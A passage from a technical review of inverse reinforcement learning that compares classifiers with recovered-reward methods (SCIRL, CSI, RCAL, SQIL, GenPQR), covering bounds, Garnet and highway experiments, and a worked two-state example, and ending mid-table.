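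They choose offsets that keep the squared rewards on sampled transitions small, and they also penalize large offsets. They also use states that the agent can never leave and where it earns nothing, such as the end of a game. The action values in those states must be zero, which fixes the offset there. This condition is information about the task, whereas the preference for small rewards is a convention, like the one in the last row of the table.

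Leaving out the offset step made the results worse on every task where they tested this, including mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robot hand. In an exact calculation the step would not change the best policy, so its benefit must come from the approximations. Possibly the offsets help by keeping the rewards small, so that less damage is done when the method cuts off extreme rewards before the regression. The complete method's rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.69 for the best of the eight alternatives. This is good evidence that the convention suited these benchmarks, but the correlation would have been different if the designer had written a shaped version of the same rewards, even with the same expert behaviour. A more transparent option is to state the condition that selects the reward, as van der Laan does in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning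 Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025).

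## Whether the recovered reward beats the classifier it came from

A classifier trained on the expert's decisions is already a policy, whereas a recovered reward yields one only after a planner with information about the dynamics has solved a control problem. Klein judged that SCIRL's advantage over a classifier on the mountain car and highway tasks probably justified the extra work. In 2013, Piot and colleagues compared the two approaches more generally. Their theory favoured the classifier, but in their experiments, which approach did better depended on the expert's reward.

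### A bound for copying the expert

Suppose the recorded states come from a distribution $\nu$, and the classifier's policy $\pi_C$ disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon_c$ over those states. For every reward $R$, including the expert's unknown one,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}\big[V^E_R(s)-V^C_R(s)\big]\ \le\ \frac{2\,C_\nu\,\lVert R\rVert_\infty}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_c ,$$

where $V^C_R$ is the classifier's value function. The coverage coefficient is

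$$C_\nu=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\max_s\frac{(\nu^\top P_E^t)(s)}{\nu(s)} .$$

The coefficient involves only the expert's movements. If $\nu$ is the expert's stationary distribution $\rho_E$, the expert's states keep that distribution at every step, so the coefficient is 1.

The proof uses the same identity as CSI's theorem, now for any reward. The difference between the two policies is the sum, along the expert's path, of what each of the expert's decisions gains if the classifier then takes over:

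$$V^E_R(s)-V^C_R(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(Q^C_R(s_t,\pi_E(s_t))-V^C_R(s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\pi_E\Big].$$

Each term is zero where the classifier agrees with the expert. Where they disagree, it is at most $2\lVert R\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible difference between two action values. The chance of a disagreement at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_c$ times the ratio inside $C_\nu$. Summing over all steps gives the theorem, which holds even if the expert is not optimal.

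Syed and Schapire proved a similar result in 2010 for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Piot and colleagues compare the two results informally by treating $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the number of steps. With a discount of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and one error in 10,000 decisions, the new bound is 2 and the older one is 200, which is no better than the limit that holds for any two policies.

The new bound is still as demanding as SCIRL's, since it improves on that automatic limit only if $C_\nu\,\varepsilon_c<1-\gamma$.

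### Two bounds on two different losses

The table compares this result with SCIRL's theorem, for starting states drawn from $\rho_E$. $C_f$ is the smaller version of SCIRL's coefficient, computed by following only the optimal policy for the recovered reward.

| | Plain classifier | SCIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Expert's value minus the classifier's | Best achievable value minus the expert's |
| Reward used to measure it | The expert's true reward $R$ | The recovered reward $R_\theta$ |
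| Bound | $\dfrac{2\lVert R\rVert_\infty\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ | $C_f\left(\dfrac{2\lVert R_\theta\rVert_\infty\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\dfrac{\bar\varepsilon_Q}{1-\gamma}\right)$ |

The SCIRL bound looks like the classifier's bound plus a term for errors in the feature expectations, with the whole sum multiplied by a coefficient that may be much larger than 1. Piot and colleagues conclude that estimating a reward only adds errors, and that theory gives no specific reason to do it.

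The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two losses use different rewards. SCIRL's theorem does not limit how badly a policy optimised for $R_\theta$ performs under $R$. In the two-state example, the expert-only shortcut produced a constant reward, for which SCIRL's loss is zero. Every policy is optimal for that reward, so a planner might return one that stays in L and moves in R. Under the original guess of 0 for L and 1 for R, that policy's value is 1 lower than the expert's in each state. A classifier that chose the expert's action in both states would match the expert's value.

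The recovered reward can also beat the classifier. Suppose the recording contains only decisions in R, and the classifier has a separate score for every state and action. Its choice in L is then arbitrary. With exact feature expectations, SCIRL trained on the same decisions assigns a higher reward to R than to L, so a planner that knows the dynamics will move out of L.

The classification error $\varepsilon_c$ also differs between SCIRL and a plain classifier, as it does between SCIRL and CSI, and it may be smaller for SCIRL on the same data.

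The proof of the classifier's bound does not depend on how the policy was obtained, so the bound also holds for a policy that a planner computes from a recovered reward, with $\varepsilon_c$ replaced by the rate at which that policy disagrees with the expert. The two approaches can therefore be compared by whether planning produces fewer disagreements than direct classification. SCIRL's theorem does not settle this, since a policy can be almost as good as the expert's under $R_\theta$ and still choose different actions.

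### Randomly generated decision problems

Piot and colleagues tested the methods on 100 Garnets, which are randomly generated decision problems. Each had 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. Every action in every state could lead to between two and five randomly chosen next states, with random probabilities. The discount factor was 0.99.

The experimenters drew a reward at random and used an optimal policy for it as the expert. Each data set was a single expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps from a random starting state. At each length, they ran each method on 100 data sets per problem, for a total of 10,000 runs per method. They scored each method by the share of the expert's value that its learned policy lost under the true reward, averaged equally over all states.

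The three competitors were a large-margin classifier, SCIRL in its expert-only form, and the relative-entropy method, which also received 50 random trajectories of ten steps. Piot and colleagues gave the classifier a separate score for every state and action so that no method would benefit from a lucky choice of features. But, as in Klein's highway tests, such a classifier learns nothing about states outside the recording.

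They repeated the experiment with three kinds of reward:

- **Dense.** Every state-action pair had its own reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier did better than both reward-based methods as the amount of data grew.
- **Sparse.** At most one pair in 50 had a reward other than zero, drawn between 0 and 1. The reward-based methods improved and the classifier got slightly worse, with particular difficulty when data were scarce.
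- **State-only.** Each state had a normally distributed reward that was the same for all actions. The reward-based methods did better still and beat the classifier, whose results deteriorated further.

Piot and colleagues attribute the pattern to how informative the immediate reward is. With dense rewards, an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward collects between 1.16 and 1.54 per step on average, depending on the number of actions, while random choices average zero. Looking ahead earns more, but a mistake loses little because the next state also offers good rewards. With sparse rewards, no action earns anything immediately in at least 80 per cent of the states. With state-only rewards, all actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so the expert's choice depends entirely on later rewards. A wrong action can then lead away from the expert's path, and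 a classifier without information about the dynamics cannot find the way back.

They acknowledge that they have no proof of this explanation, and the experiment cannot distinguish it from a simpler one they also mention. Reward-based methods may do better on state-only and sparse rewards because there is less to learn. A dense reward consists of 250 to 1,000 unrelated numbers, a state-only reward of 50 to 100, and a sparse reward mostly of zeros. The relative-entropy method showed the same pattern as SCIRL, so SCIRL's shortcut alone does not explain the pattern.

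As in Klein's highway tests, the planner also used the complete dynamics, which the classifier did not have. Piot and colleagues optimised the recovered rewards by policy iteration, an exact method, so that an approximate planner's errors would not affect the comparison. This is a sensible way to judge the quality of a reward, but it makes the classifier's success with dense rewards more impressive.

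### When the transition probabilities change

A reward could be more useful than a policy if the environment changes after the demonstrations. To test this, Piot and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each Garnet, keeping the states that each action could lead to but changing their probabilities. They trained every method on demonstrations from the original problem, then compared its policy in each altered version with one that was optimal there for the true reward.

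They also evaluated the original expert's policy in the altered problems. An imitator with unlimited data and no errors would learn exactly this policy, so they treat its performance as the best that any method with a fixed policy can achieve. An imperfect copy might do better in some altered problem by luck, but the demonstrations contain no information that would make this likely.

The two-state example can show how a reward overcomes this limit. Suppose moving out of L succeeds with probability 0.8, while an agent that tries to stay there slips into R with probability 0.2. An expert that wants to be in R moves, and the value of L is 0.89. If the two probabilities are swapped, an agent that still moves gets only 0.33. A planner given the new dynamics and a higher reward for R than for L will instead choose to stay, which brings the value of L back to 0.89.

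With dense rewards, the original expert's policy remained close to optimal in the altered problems, and the classifier was again the best choice. With sparse rewards, the policies from the recovered rewards outperformed the original expert's policy once the demonstrations were long enough. With state-only rewards, they needed less data to outperform it, and the original expert's policy and the classifier both lost much of their value.

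This is the strongest result in favour of estimating a reward, since an imitator could not have closed the gap with more demonstrations in the original problem. However, using the reward this way requires knowing the new dynamics, and the changes affected only the probabilities of outcomes that were already possible. Piot and colleagues suggest that a system dealing with people faces a similar situation, since each person might present a slightly different version of the same decision problem.

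Not every recovered reward would have this advantage. With scores of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the other, CSI's exact reward is 0.5 for copying the expert and −0.5 for deviating, both before and after the swap. A planner with this reward keeps moving out of L, just as the classifier does. To benefit from replanning, the reward must reflect where the expert wanted to be. Piot and colleagues did not include CSI in these experiments.

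### CSI and its own classifier

Even when the dynamics stay the same, CSI's recovered reward has no clear advantage over its classifier. The classifier is optimal for the exact reward $R_C$ in every state, so a perfect planner given that reward can only return the classifier's own choices or others that tie with them. Piot, Geist and Pietquin show more generally, in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the inverse Bellman equation gives a one-to-one correspondence between the solutions of the two problems.

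Yet CSI did beat its own classifier in Klein's tests. Klein left the classifier out of the plots for CSI because it had already done worse than the reward-based methods under the same protocol. On mountain car, that classifier was the same support vector machine that CSI used as its first step. The improvement must therefore come from differences between the fitted reward and $R_C$, or from errors in the planner.

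On the highway, the planner used the known dynamics, and the earlier calculation for that task indicates where the gain came from. The best score was 0.8 in a recorded state and 0 elsewhere, with a discount of 0.9. For an action that leads from an unrecorded state to a recorded one, the exact reward is 0 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.72. This cancels the benefit of reaching the recorded state, so the planner, like the classifier, does not favor that action. The regression's training data contain no such transition, and it predicts a reward of 0. Entering the recorded state is then worth 0.72, so the planner favors the action that leads there.

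In CSI's theorem, departures from $R_C$ can only loosen the guarantee, but here a departure seems to have made the reward useful. That departure amounts to assuming that familiar states are good, which does not follow from the expert's choices.

### Later tests with sampled transitions

The advantage of a recovered reward is less certain when the planner has to learn from recorded transitions. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, tested this case on the highway task again, using least-squares policy iteration to optimise SCIRL's rewards from a fixed set of transitions. The competing classifier was stronger than the one in the Garnet tests. It was a sum of 30 decision trees, which can generalise between states without hand-chosen features.

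When the data contained only the expert's transitions, the planner did not converge and SCIRL's reward was of little use. When Piot and colleagues added 100 random trajectories of ten steps each, the planner found good policies and SCIRL outperformed the classifier by a wide margin. It did about as well as RCAL, a version of the same classifier with an added penalty on the reward it implies. SCIRL's original form learns its reward from the expert's transitions alone, so the random ones probably improved the results by giving the planner data on the effects of other actions.

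The same paper includes a harder set of Garnets. Each had up to 100,000 states, arranged on a grid with two to five dimensions, and each action led to a cluster of neighbouring states. A tenth of the states had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. SCIRL had done well with sparse, state-only rewards like this a year earlier, but here it did poorly with expert data alone. Piot and colleagues blame the planner, which worked on small problems and failed on large ones, and features that may not have suited the task. The boosted classifier came close to RCAL, the best method in that test.

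Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2019 on mountain car and two other standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link pendulum. They used only the expert's data, between one and 1,000 complete episodes, both to learn the reward and to optimise it. SCIRL did worse than a neural network trained to predict the expert's next action and the state that followed, even though SCIRL started from that network's policy and features. They attribute this to the least-squares estimates of the feature expectations, which depend heavily on how well the data cover the task, and to settings that were hard to tune.

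On mountain car, this reverses Klein's result. Klein gave the planner 5,000 random transitions, which may explain much of the difference. SCIRL was also a baseline in a paper that proposed a competitor, and the averages cover only five trials. The competitor, which estimates feature expectations with a neural network, matched or exceeded the imitator using the same expert data. It too started from the imitator's policy, so matching the imitator is weak evidence that the reward helped, and the cases where it did better are stronger evidence.

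## Penalising the reward that a classifier implies

Reward-regularised classification (RCAL) trains a classifier and outputs its policy directly, so it doesn't need a planner to turn a recovered reward into a policy. During training, it also calculates the reward that the classifier's scores imply and penalises large values of that reward. The implied reward depends on the dynamics, so the penalty gives the classifier information about them without the need to solve a control problem.

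### The objective

Piot and colleagues use two data sets, one with $N_E$ expert decisions and one with $N_P$ transitions $(s_j,a_j,s_j')$. The transitions can come from any behaviour, and the expert's own are enough to run the algorithm. The objective is

$$J_{\text{RCAL}}(q)=\frac1{N_E}\sum_{i=1}^{N_E}\Big[\max_a\big(q(s_i,a)+\ell(s_i,a)\big)-q(s_i,a_i)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{N_P}\sum_{j=1}^{N_P}\Big|q(s_j,a_j)-\gamma\max_{a'}q(s_j',a')\Big| .$$

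The first part is the large-margin loss without its penalty on the weights. The second part contains $\hat r_j$, the same number that CSI calculates for its regression. With $\lambda=0$, the method is a plain classifier.

The penalty is based on the assumption that the expert's reward is zero for most states and actions. Penalising absolute values suits this assumption because it can push many rewards to exactly zero, while penalising squares tends to leave many small values. Piot and colleagues drew the assumption from their earlier Garnet experiments, from which they concluded that rewards are sparse in problems where looking ahead matters. But classifiers in those experiments did even worse when rewards depended only on the state, and those rewards were almost never zero, so sparsity is at best a rough sign that the dynamics matter.

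*Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data*, a later paper by Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2016), gives another interpretation of the penalty, as a measure of how far the scores are from satisfying the Bellman equation for a reward of zero. Only scores of zero satisfy that equation everywhere, so the penalty pulls all scores towards zero while the classification loss pushes the scores of the expert's actions above the others. If real rewards are available, using them in place of the zero reward gives a related method that combines rewards with demonstrations.

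### Random next states

In CSI, random next states add noise to $\hat r_j$, but the regression averages it out. RCAL takes the absolute value before averaging, so the noise does not cancel.

Suppose the scores in the two-state example are 0 for staying and 1 for moving in L, and 3 for staying and 2 for moving in R. Suppose also that moving out of L succeeds only half the time. A success gives $\hat r=1-\tfrac12\times3=-0.5$, and a failure gives $1-\tfrac12\times1=0.5$. The implied reward is the average of these, zero, but the penalty is 0.5 every time, so more data does not reduce it.

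This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average absolute value is at least the absolute value of the average. Piot and colleagues conclude that their penalty is stricter than the one they wanted, since a small penalty guarantees a small implied reward in the long run. However, the penalty also penalises score functions whose best scores differ between possible next states, even if the implied reward is zero. The 2016 paper calls the resulting bias uncontrolled and suggests averaging the best scores over similar recorded transitions before taking the absolute value. Its experiments avoid the problem by using deterministic dynamics.

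### Training with trees

The large-margin loss is convex, so each of its local minima is also a global minimum. The penalty is not convex, because it subtracts a maximum inside an absolute value. Gradient descent on the whole objective may therefore stop at a poor solution.

Piot and colleagues accept this risk and train RCAL by boosting, which builds the score function as a sum of simple classifiers. All scores start at zero. Each round has three steps:

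1. List the scores that should change. The expert's action should go up and its strongest rival down. If a recorded transition has a positive implied reward, the score of the action taken should go down and the best score in the next state should go up. For a negative implied reward, both directions are reversed.
2. Train a classification tree to predict "up" or "down" for any state and action. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value in all their experiments, the actions taken in the transitions together have a tenth of the weight of the expert's actions.
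3. Add the tree's predictions to the scores, multiplied by a step size of 1 in the first round, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on.

After 30 rounds no score can be above 4 or below −4, so the step sizes also limit the implied reward.

The 2016 paper replaces gradient descent with a method for minimising a difference of two convex functions. The penalty can be written in that form because $|f-g|=2\max(f,g)-(f+g)$. The method replaces the subtracted function with a linear approximation at the current solution, minimises the resulting convex function, and repeats. The objective never gets worse from one repetition to the next, but the method doesn't guarantee a global minimum. It did better than gradient descent on 86.6 per cent of 2,000 data sets from deterministic Garnets, though Piot and colleagues describe the improvement as slight.

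### Which offsets the penalty chooses

Plain classification leaves the state offsets free, and the penalty can settle them. Suppose the expert's action leads by exactly 1 in both states of the two-state example, and let $b_L$ and $b_R$ be the offsets added to scores of 1 and 0. The implied rewards are

- $\tfrac12(b_L-1)$ for staying in L
- $b_L-\tfrac12b_R+\tfrac12$ for moving out of L
- $\tfrac12(b_R+1)$ for staying in R
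- $b_R-\tfrac12b_L-\tfrac12$ for moving out of R.

The result depends on which transitions enter the penalty.

| Transitions in the penalty | Offsets in L and R | L, stay | L, move | R, stay | R, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equally weighted | −⅓, ⅓ | −⅔ | 0 | ⅔ | 0 |
| The expert's two | −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With all four transitions, minimising the penalty gives the offsets with the smallest sum of absolute rewards, one of the conventions already compared for CSI. The sum is 4/3, an average of 1/3 per transition. Holding the leads at 1 doesn't change this result, because at $\lambda=0.1$ a smaller lead would increase the classification loss by more than it reduced the penalty. For SCIRL's reward of −1 in L and 1 in R, the sum is 4, so RCAL heavily penalises a reward that depends on the state alone.

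With only the expert's transitions, the penalty falls to zero. The implied reward is −1 for any deviation from the expert and contains no preference for R over L. The same solution exists in every problem, because scoring the expert's action 0 in each recorded state and every other action −1 makes both parts of the objective zero, whatever the dynamics. The recorded next states therefore don't constrain a classifier that can set each score separately. Any benefit from the penalty must come from the way the trees share scores between states, or from stopping the training early.

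In both rows the classifier makes the same choices, so the penalty matters only to someone who wants the reward. It can change the policy in states where the expert left no decisions. Suppose the expert's data contain only staying in R, while all four transitions are available from other behaviour. A plain classifier has no reason to prefer either action in L. RCAL's objective is smallest with these scores:

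| State | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| L | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| R | 4/3 | ⅓ |

The classifier now moves out of L, although its training data contain no expert actions there. The implied reward is ⅔ for staying in R and zero for everything else. A high score in R raises the score of the action that leads there, because any other score would imply a nonzero reward in L. The transition out of R is essential because, without it, all scores except the one for moving out of R could be zero without penalty, and the two actions in L would tie.

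### Highway and structured Garnets

The highway and Garnet tests in which SCIRL's results depended heavily on its planner were designed to evaluate RCAL. On the highway, Piot and colleagues gave each method five expert trajectories of up to several hundred steps and repeated the test on 100 data sets for each trajectory length. They compared RCAL with SCIRL, the relative-entropy method and the same boosted classifier with $\lambda=0$.

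With expert transitions alone, RCAL did better than the boosted classifier. Adding the 100 random trajectories widened its lead considerably. RCAL then reached its best performance with less expert data than SCIRL did. It used 30 trees, while SCIRL's policy relied on 3,645 features, one for each combination of state and action.

The second test used 100 of the large grid-shaped Garnets, with 100 expert trajectories per problem at each length. The experimenters also added a single classification tree to the competing methods. With expert data alone, RCAL did only slightly better than the boosted classifier, and ten trees were enough for a good result. When the experimenters added the same amount of random data as in the highway experiment, RCAL clearly beat every competitor. Its results varied little between runs, and using more than 30 trees would have improved them further.

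The pattern fits the two-state calculation, in which the expert's own transitions may not constrain the scores but varied transitions do. But both tests suited RCAL's assumption, because their rewards were mostly zero. *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine* (Geist, 2016), a later review of this work, reports that RCAL generally did better than classification and inverse reinforcement learning, even in settings that favoured one or the other. It also notes that RCAL has no theoretical guarantee and, like other methods that output a policy, performs poorly when the dynamics change.

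### Sets of optimal actions

In *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Piot and colleagues put the classification methods into a common framework. The framework is based on set-policies, which assign each state a non-empty set of actions instead of one action. An ordinary policy corresponds to the set-policy that contains the actions it takes with positive probability in each state. Every reward has an optimal set-policy, which contains all the optimal actions in each state.

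Geist uses these sets to state the inverse problem more precisely. The usual requirement is that the expert's actions lie within the optimal sets for the recovered reward. The zero reward meets this requirement because its optimal sets contain every action. Geist reverses the requirement: every action that is optimal for the recovered reward must be one the expert takes. If the expert is optimal for its true reward, any policy that is optimal for the recovered reward is then optimal for the true one. In the two-state example, the expert's sets are {move} in L and {stay} in R. A constant reward has the optimal set {stay, move} in both states, so it doesn't meet the reversed requirement.

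Because the inverse Bellman equation is one-to-one, it matches all the score functions that rank a given set of actions first with all the rewards for which those actions are optimal. CSI searches for a solution among the score functions and SCIRL among the rewards. RCAL searches among score functions too, but measures their complexity by the rewards they match. Geist writes this as a general recipe:

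$$\text{classification loss of } q\;+\;\lambda\times\text{complexity of the reward that } q \text{ implies.}$$

Any score-based classifier and any measure of complexity can go into it, so the sum of absolute rewards is only one option.

The framework gives a clear reason to reject the zero reward, but it doesn't select one reward among those that remain. Both rewards in the table of offsets have the expert's sets as their optimal sets. The guarantee about the true reward also holds only if the classifier is right in every state and the dynamics stay the same.

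### From a penalty to constant rewards

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, adapted RCAL to neural networks and to agents that can practise in the environment. Their regularised behavioural cloning (behavioural cloning is another name for copying an expert by classification) differs from RCAL in three ways:

- The classifier is probabilistic. It chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the smooth function $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ replaces the best score in a state.
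- The penalty squares the implied reward, which makes it easier to differentiate. Reddy and colleagues still call it a sparsity prior, although squares do not favour exact zeros.
- The transitions come from the expert and from the learner's own attempts, which it repeats as its policy improves.

A short calculation connects this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning. Let $x=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ be the implied reward of an expert transition and $\kappa$ the weight of the penalty. The classification loss for that transition is $V(s)-Q(s,a)$, and completing the square gives

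$$V(s)-Q(s,a)+\kappa x^2=\kappa\Big(x-\frac1{2\kappa}\Big)^2+V(s)-\gamma V(s')-\frac1{4\kappa}.$$

The first term on the right is the error that a Q-learning algorithm would minimise if the expert's transition had earned a reward of $1/(2\kappa)$. The learner's own transitions have no classification loss, so their target remains zero. If the discount is 1, the differences $V(s)-V(s')$ along a trajectory sum to the value of the first state, because the value of the last is zero by assumption. A lower discount also leaves a small penalty on the value of each later state.

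SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) drops these leftover terms. It runs Q-learning with a reward of 1 for every expert transition and 0 for every transition of the learner's own. Reddy and colleagues compared it with the regularised classifier on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, starting the learner either where the expert started or in a position that the demonstrations never visited. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs. The expert's success rate was 0.93 from the new start and 0.89 from the usual one.

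| Method | New start | Expert's start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Regularised classifier | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| SQIL | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SQIL, expert transitions only | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| SQIL, discount of zero | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| SQIL, other transitions from random actions | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The penalty made a very large difference from the new start but almost none from the expert's start. The variants of SQIL help to explain why. With a discount of zero, training shrinks the learner's scores but ignores where actions lead, and this variant achieved less than half of SQIL's success rate. Using only expert transitions was almost useless, as the two-state example suggests. Random transitions, which RCAL used in its tests, helped much less than the learner's own attempts.

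Reddy and colleagues suggest that the regularised classifier did worse than SQIL because it has an extra penalty on the value of the first state. But SQIL is worse than RCAL for finding out what an expert wants, because its reward is just a label, chosen in advance, for copying the expert. Reddy and colleagues leave recovering the expert's reward to future work.

### Later versions of the penalty

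More recent work arrives at a similar objective without assuming sparsity. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the aim of matching how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there. With one particular measure of the mismatch, the chi-squared divergence, they obtain

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\lambda\big(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')\big)^2-\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

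The last term is the usual loss for a probabilistic classifier. Since $V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals the score $Q(s,a)$, the quantity being squared is again the implied reward. The paper presents this objective as an extension of RCAL and uses it to fine-tune language models. The results match or exceed those of ordinary training, and the output is more varied.

This version uses only expert data, so it shares a weakness with RCAL. If the expert always makes the same choice in a given state, a flexible model can bring both the classification loss and the penalty close to zero by giving that choice a score of 0 and every other choice a very low score. The next states then have no influence on the scores. If the data contain several choices for the same state, such as different continuations of the same text, the classification loss cannot reach zero and the penalty affects the scores more.

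*RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) penalises the squared distance between the implied reward and a target that adapts during training, whereas RCAL's target is always zero.

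## Probabilistic classification with a stated normalisation

RCAL's penalty selects one reward out of many as a side effect of training. GenPQR (generalised policy-to-Q-to-reward) lets the user make that choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) presents the method, which is designed for experts who choose partly at random. A classifier first estimates the probability of each action. The user then states a condition on the reward, for example that doing nothing earns zero, and a series of regressions finds the one reward that satisfies the condition and explains the probabilities.

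### The softmax model of choice

An expert who always takes the best action reveals only which action ranks first. In the softmax model, the expert takes better actions more often, with probabilities

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}} .$$

The action values follow the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)} .$$

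The soft value $V$ replaces the best action value and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 0.69 for two actions.

Two different accounts of the expert's behaviour lead to this model. In the first, the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. In the second, which economists prefer, each action's reward includes a random shock that the expert can see but the observer cannot. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities take exactly the softmax form. Both accounts imply the same rewards, so the observer need not decide between them.

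Taking logarithms gives $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, so the difference between two actions' log-probabilities equals the difference between their action values. Suppose the expert in the two-state example takes its usual action (moving in L, staying in R) 80 per cent of the time. Since log 0.8 − log 0.2 = 1.39, the usual action has a value 1.39 higher than the other action in each state. The action frequencies determine the size of this gap, which was set by convention in the large-margin classifier.

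The classifier now needs accurate probabilities as well as accurate predictions. With two actions, a classifier that gives the expert's usual action a probability of 60 per cent makes the same predictions as one that gives it 80 per cent, but the gap between the actions' log-probabilities is 0.41 instead of 1.39.

The unit of these values is still arbitrary. A more general model divides the action values by a temperature $\tau$ before exponentiating, so a lower temperature makes the expert more consistent. Choices then determine only $r/\tau$ and, as van der Laan and colleagues note, cannot identify $\tau$ alone. The original guess of 0 in L and 1 in R produces the 80 per cent expert at a temperature of 0.36, and rewards of 0 and 2.77 produce the same expert at a temperature of 1. Both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

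The softmax model also removes the main difficulty with expert-only data. A softmax expert takes every action with positive probability, so a long enough recording includes them all.

### Bus engines and anchor actions

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) recount much of the history in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. In 1987 John Rust modelled how the manager of a bus fleet decides when to replace engines. Maintenance costs rise with mileage, while a new engine is a large one-off expense that resets the mileage. Rust searched for the costs that made the manager's recorded decisions most likely, solving a complete planning problem for each candidate set of costs. Abbeel and Ng's method has the same computationally demanding loop.

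In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to estimate rewards without solving the planning problem for each candidate reward. Choice probabilities determine the differences between action values, so Hotz and Miller could estimate the probabilities first and then use them to estimate the rewards. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that, given the discount factor, the dynamics and the choice probabilities, the reward of one action in every state determines all the other rewards.

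An action with a known reward is an anchor action. For a company it might be staying out of a market, which earns nothing. Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), in *Deep PQR*, combined this idea with neural networks. Their method, DeepPQR, has four steps:

1. Estimate the expert's policy. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which one network learns to tell the expert's decisions from a learner's while the learner tries to imitate the expert.
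2. Estimate the action value of the anchor action $a_0$, whose known reward is $g(s)$, from
$$Q(s,a_0)=g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s',a_0)-\log\pi(a_0\mid s')\,\big|\,s,a_0\big].$$
3. Add $\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)$ to get the action value of any other action.
4. Train another network to predict the soft value of the next state, and subtract its discounted prediction from the action value to get the reward.

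The expression inside the expectation in step 2 is the soft value of the next state, written in terms of the anchor action alone. The step therefore amounts to evaluating a decision problem with only one action, so it requires no optimisation.

Geng and colleagues applied DeepPQR to 11 airlines deciding which of 1,770 routes between US cities to serve, with staying out as the anchor. The five routes with the highest estimated rewards for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub. When the researchers raised the number of non-stop competitors from five to nine, the model predicted that most airlines would enter fewer markets. American was the exception, and Geng and colleagues suspected that unobserved factors had distorted the estimate. The Dallas result is a sensible check, but nobody could compare these rewards with the airlines' actual profits.

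Step 2 can use only the transitions in which the expert chose the anchor action. If that action is rare, this step leaves most of the recorded data unused.

### Log-probabilities as a reward

GenPQR starts from an observation that needs no anchor. Use the log-probability of each action as its reward:

$$r_0(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

If the soft value of every state is zero, the soft Bellman equation gives $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The soft value is then the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities, which is log 1 = 0, as assumed. The softmax of these action values is $\pi$, so the classifier provides a reward that explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, without any knowledge of the dynamics.

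It is one of many. Every other reward that explains the same probabilities has the form

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+c(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,c(s'),$$

where $c$ can be any bounded function on states. This is potential-based shaping again, and $c(s)$ is the soft value of state $s$ under the new reward. Classification has settled everything except one number per state.

A normalisation settles those numbers too. The user chooses a reference policy $\mu$ and a function $g$, and requires that

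$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s)\qquad\text{in every state } s.$$

If $\mu$ always picks the same action, this fixes that action's reward, as in DeepPQR. If $\mu$ picks all actions equally often and $g$ is zero, the rewards in each state must average zero. Substituting the general form of $r$ into the condition gives an equation for $c$:

$$c(s)=g(s)-\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{a,s'}\mu(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,c(s').$$

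This is an ordinary Bellman equation for the value of the fixed policy $\mu$. It is linear, contains no maximum, and has exactly one bounded solution when the discount is below 1. Choosing a normalisation therefore requires one policy evaluation.

In the two-state example, suppose the user fixes the reward of "stay" at 0. In L, the log-probability of staying is −1.61, so $c(L)$ = 1.61 + ½ $c(L)$, which gives $c(L)$ = 3.22. In R, it is −0.22, so $c(R)$ = 0.45. The reward for moving out of L is then −0.22 + 3.22 − ½ × 0.45 = 2.77, and the reward for moving out of R is −2.77. The table lists three other rewards that explain the same 80 per cent expert.

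| Condition | L, stay | L, move | R, stay | R, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
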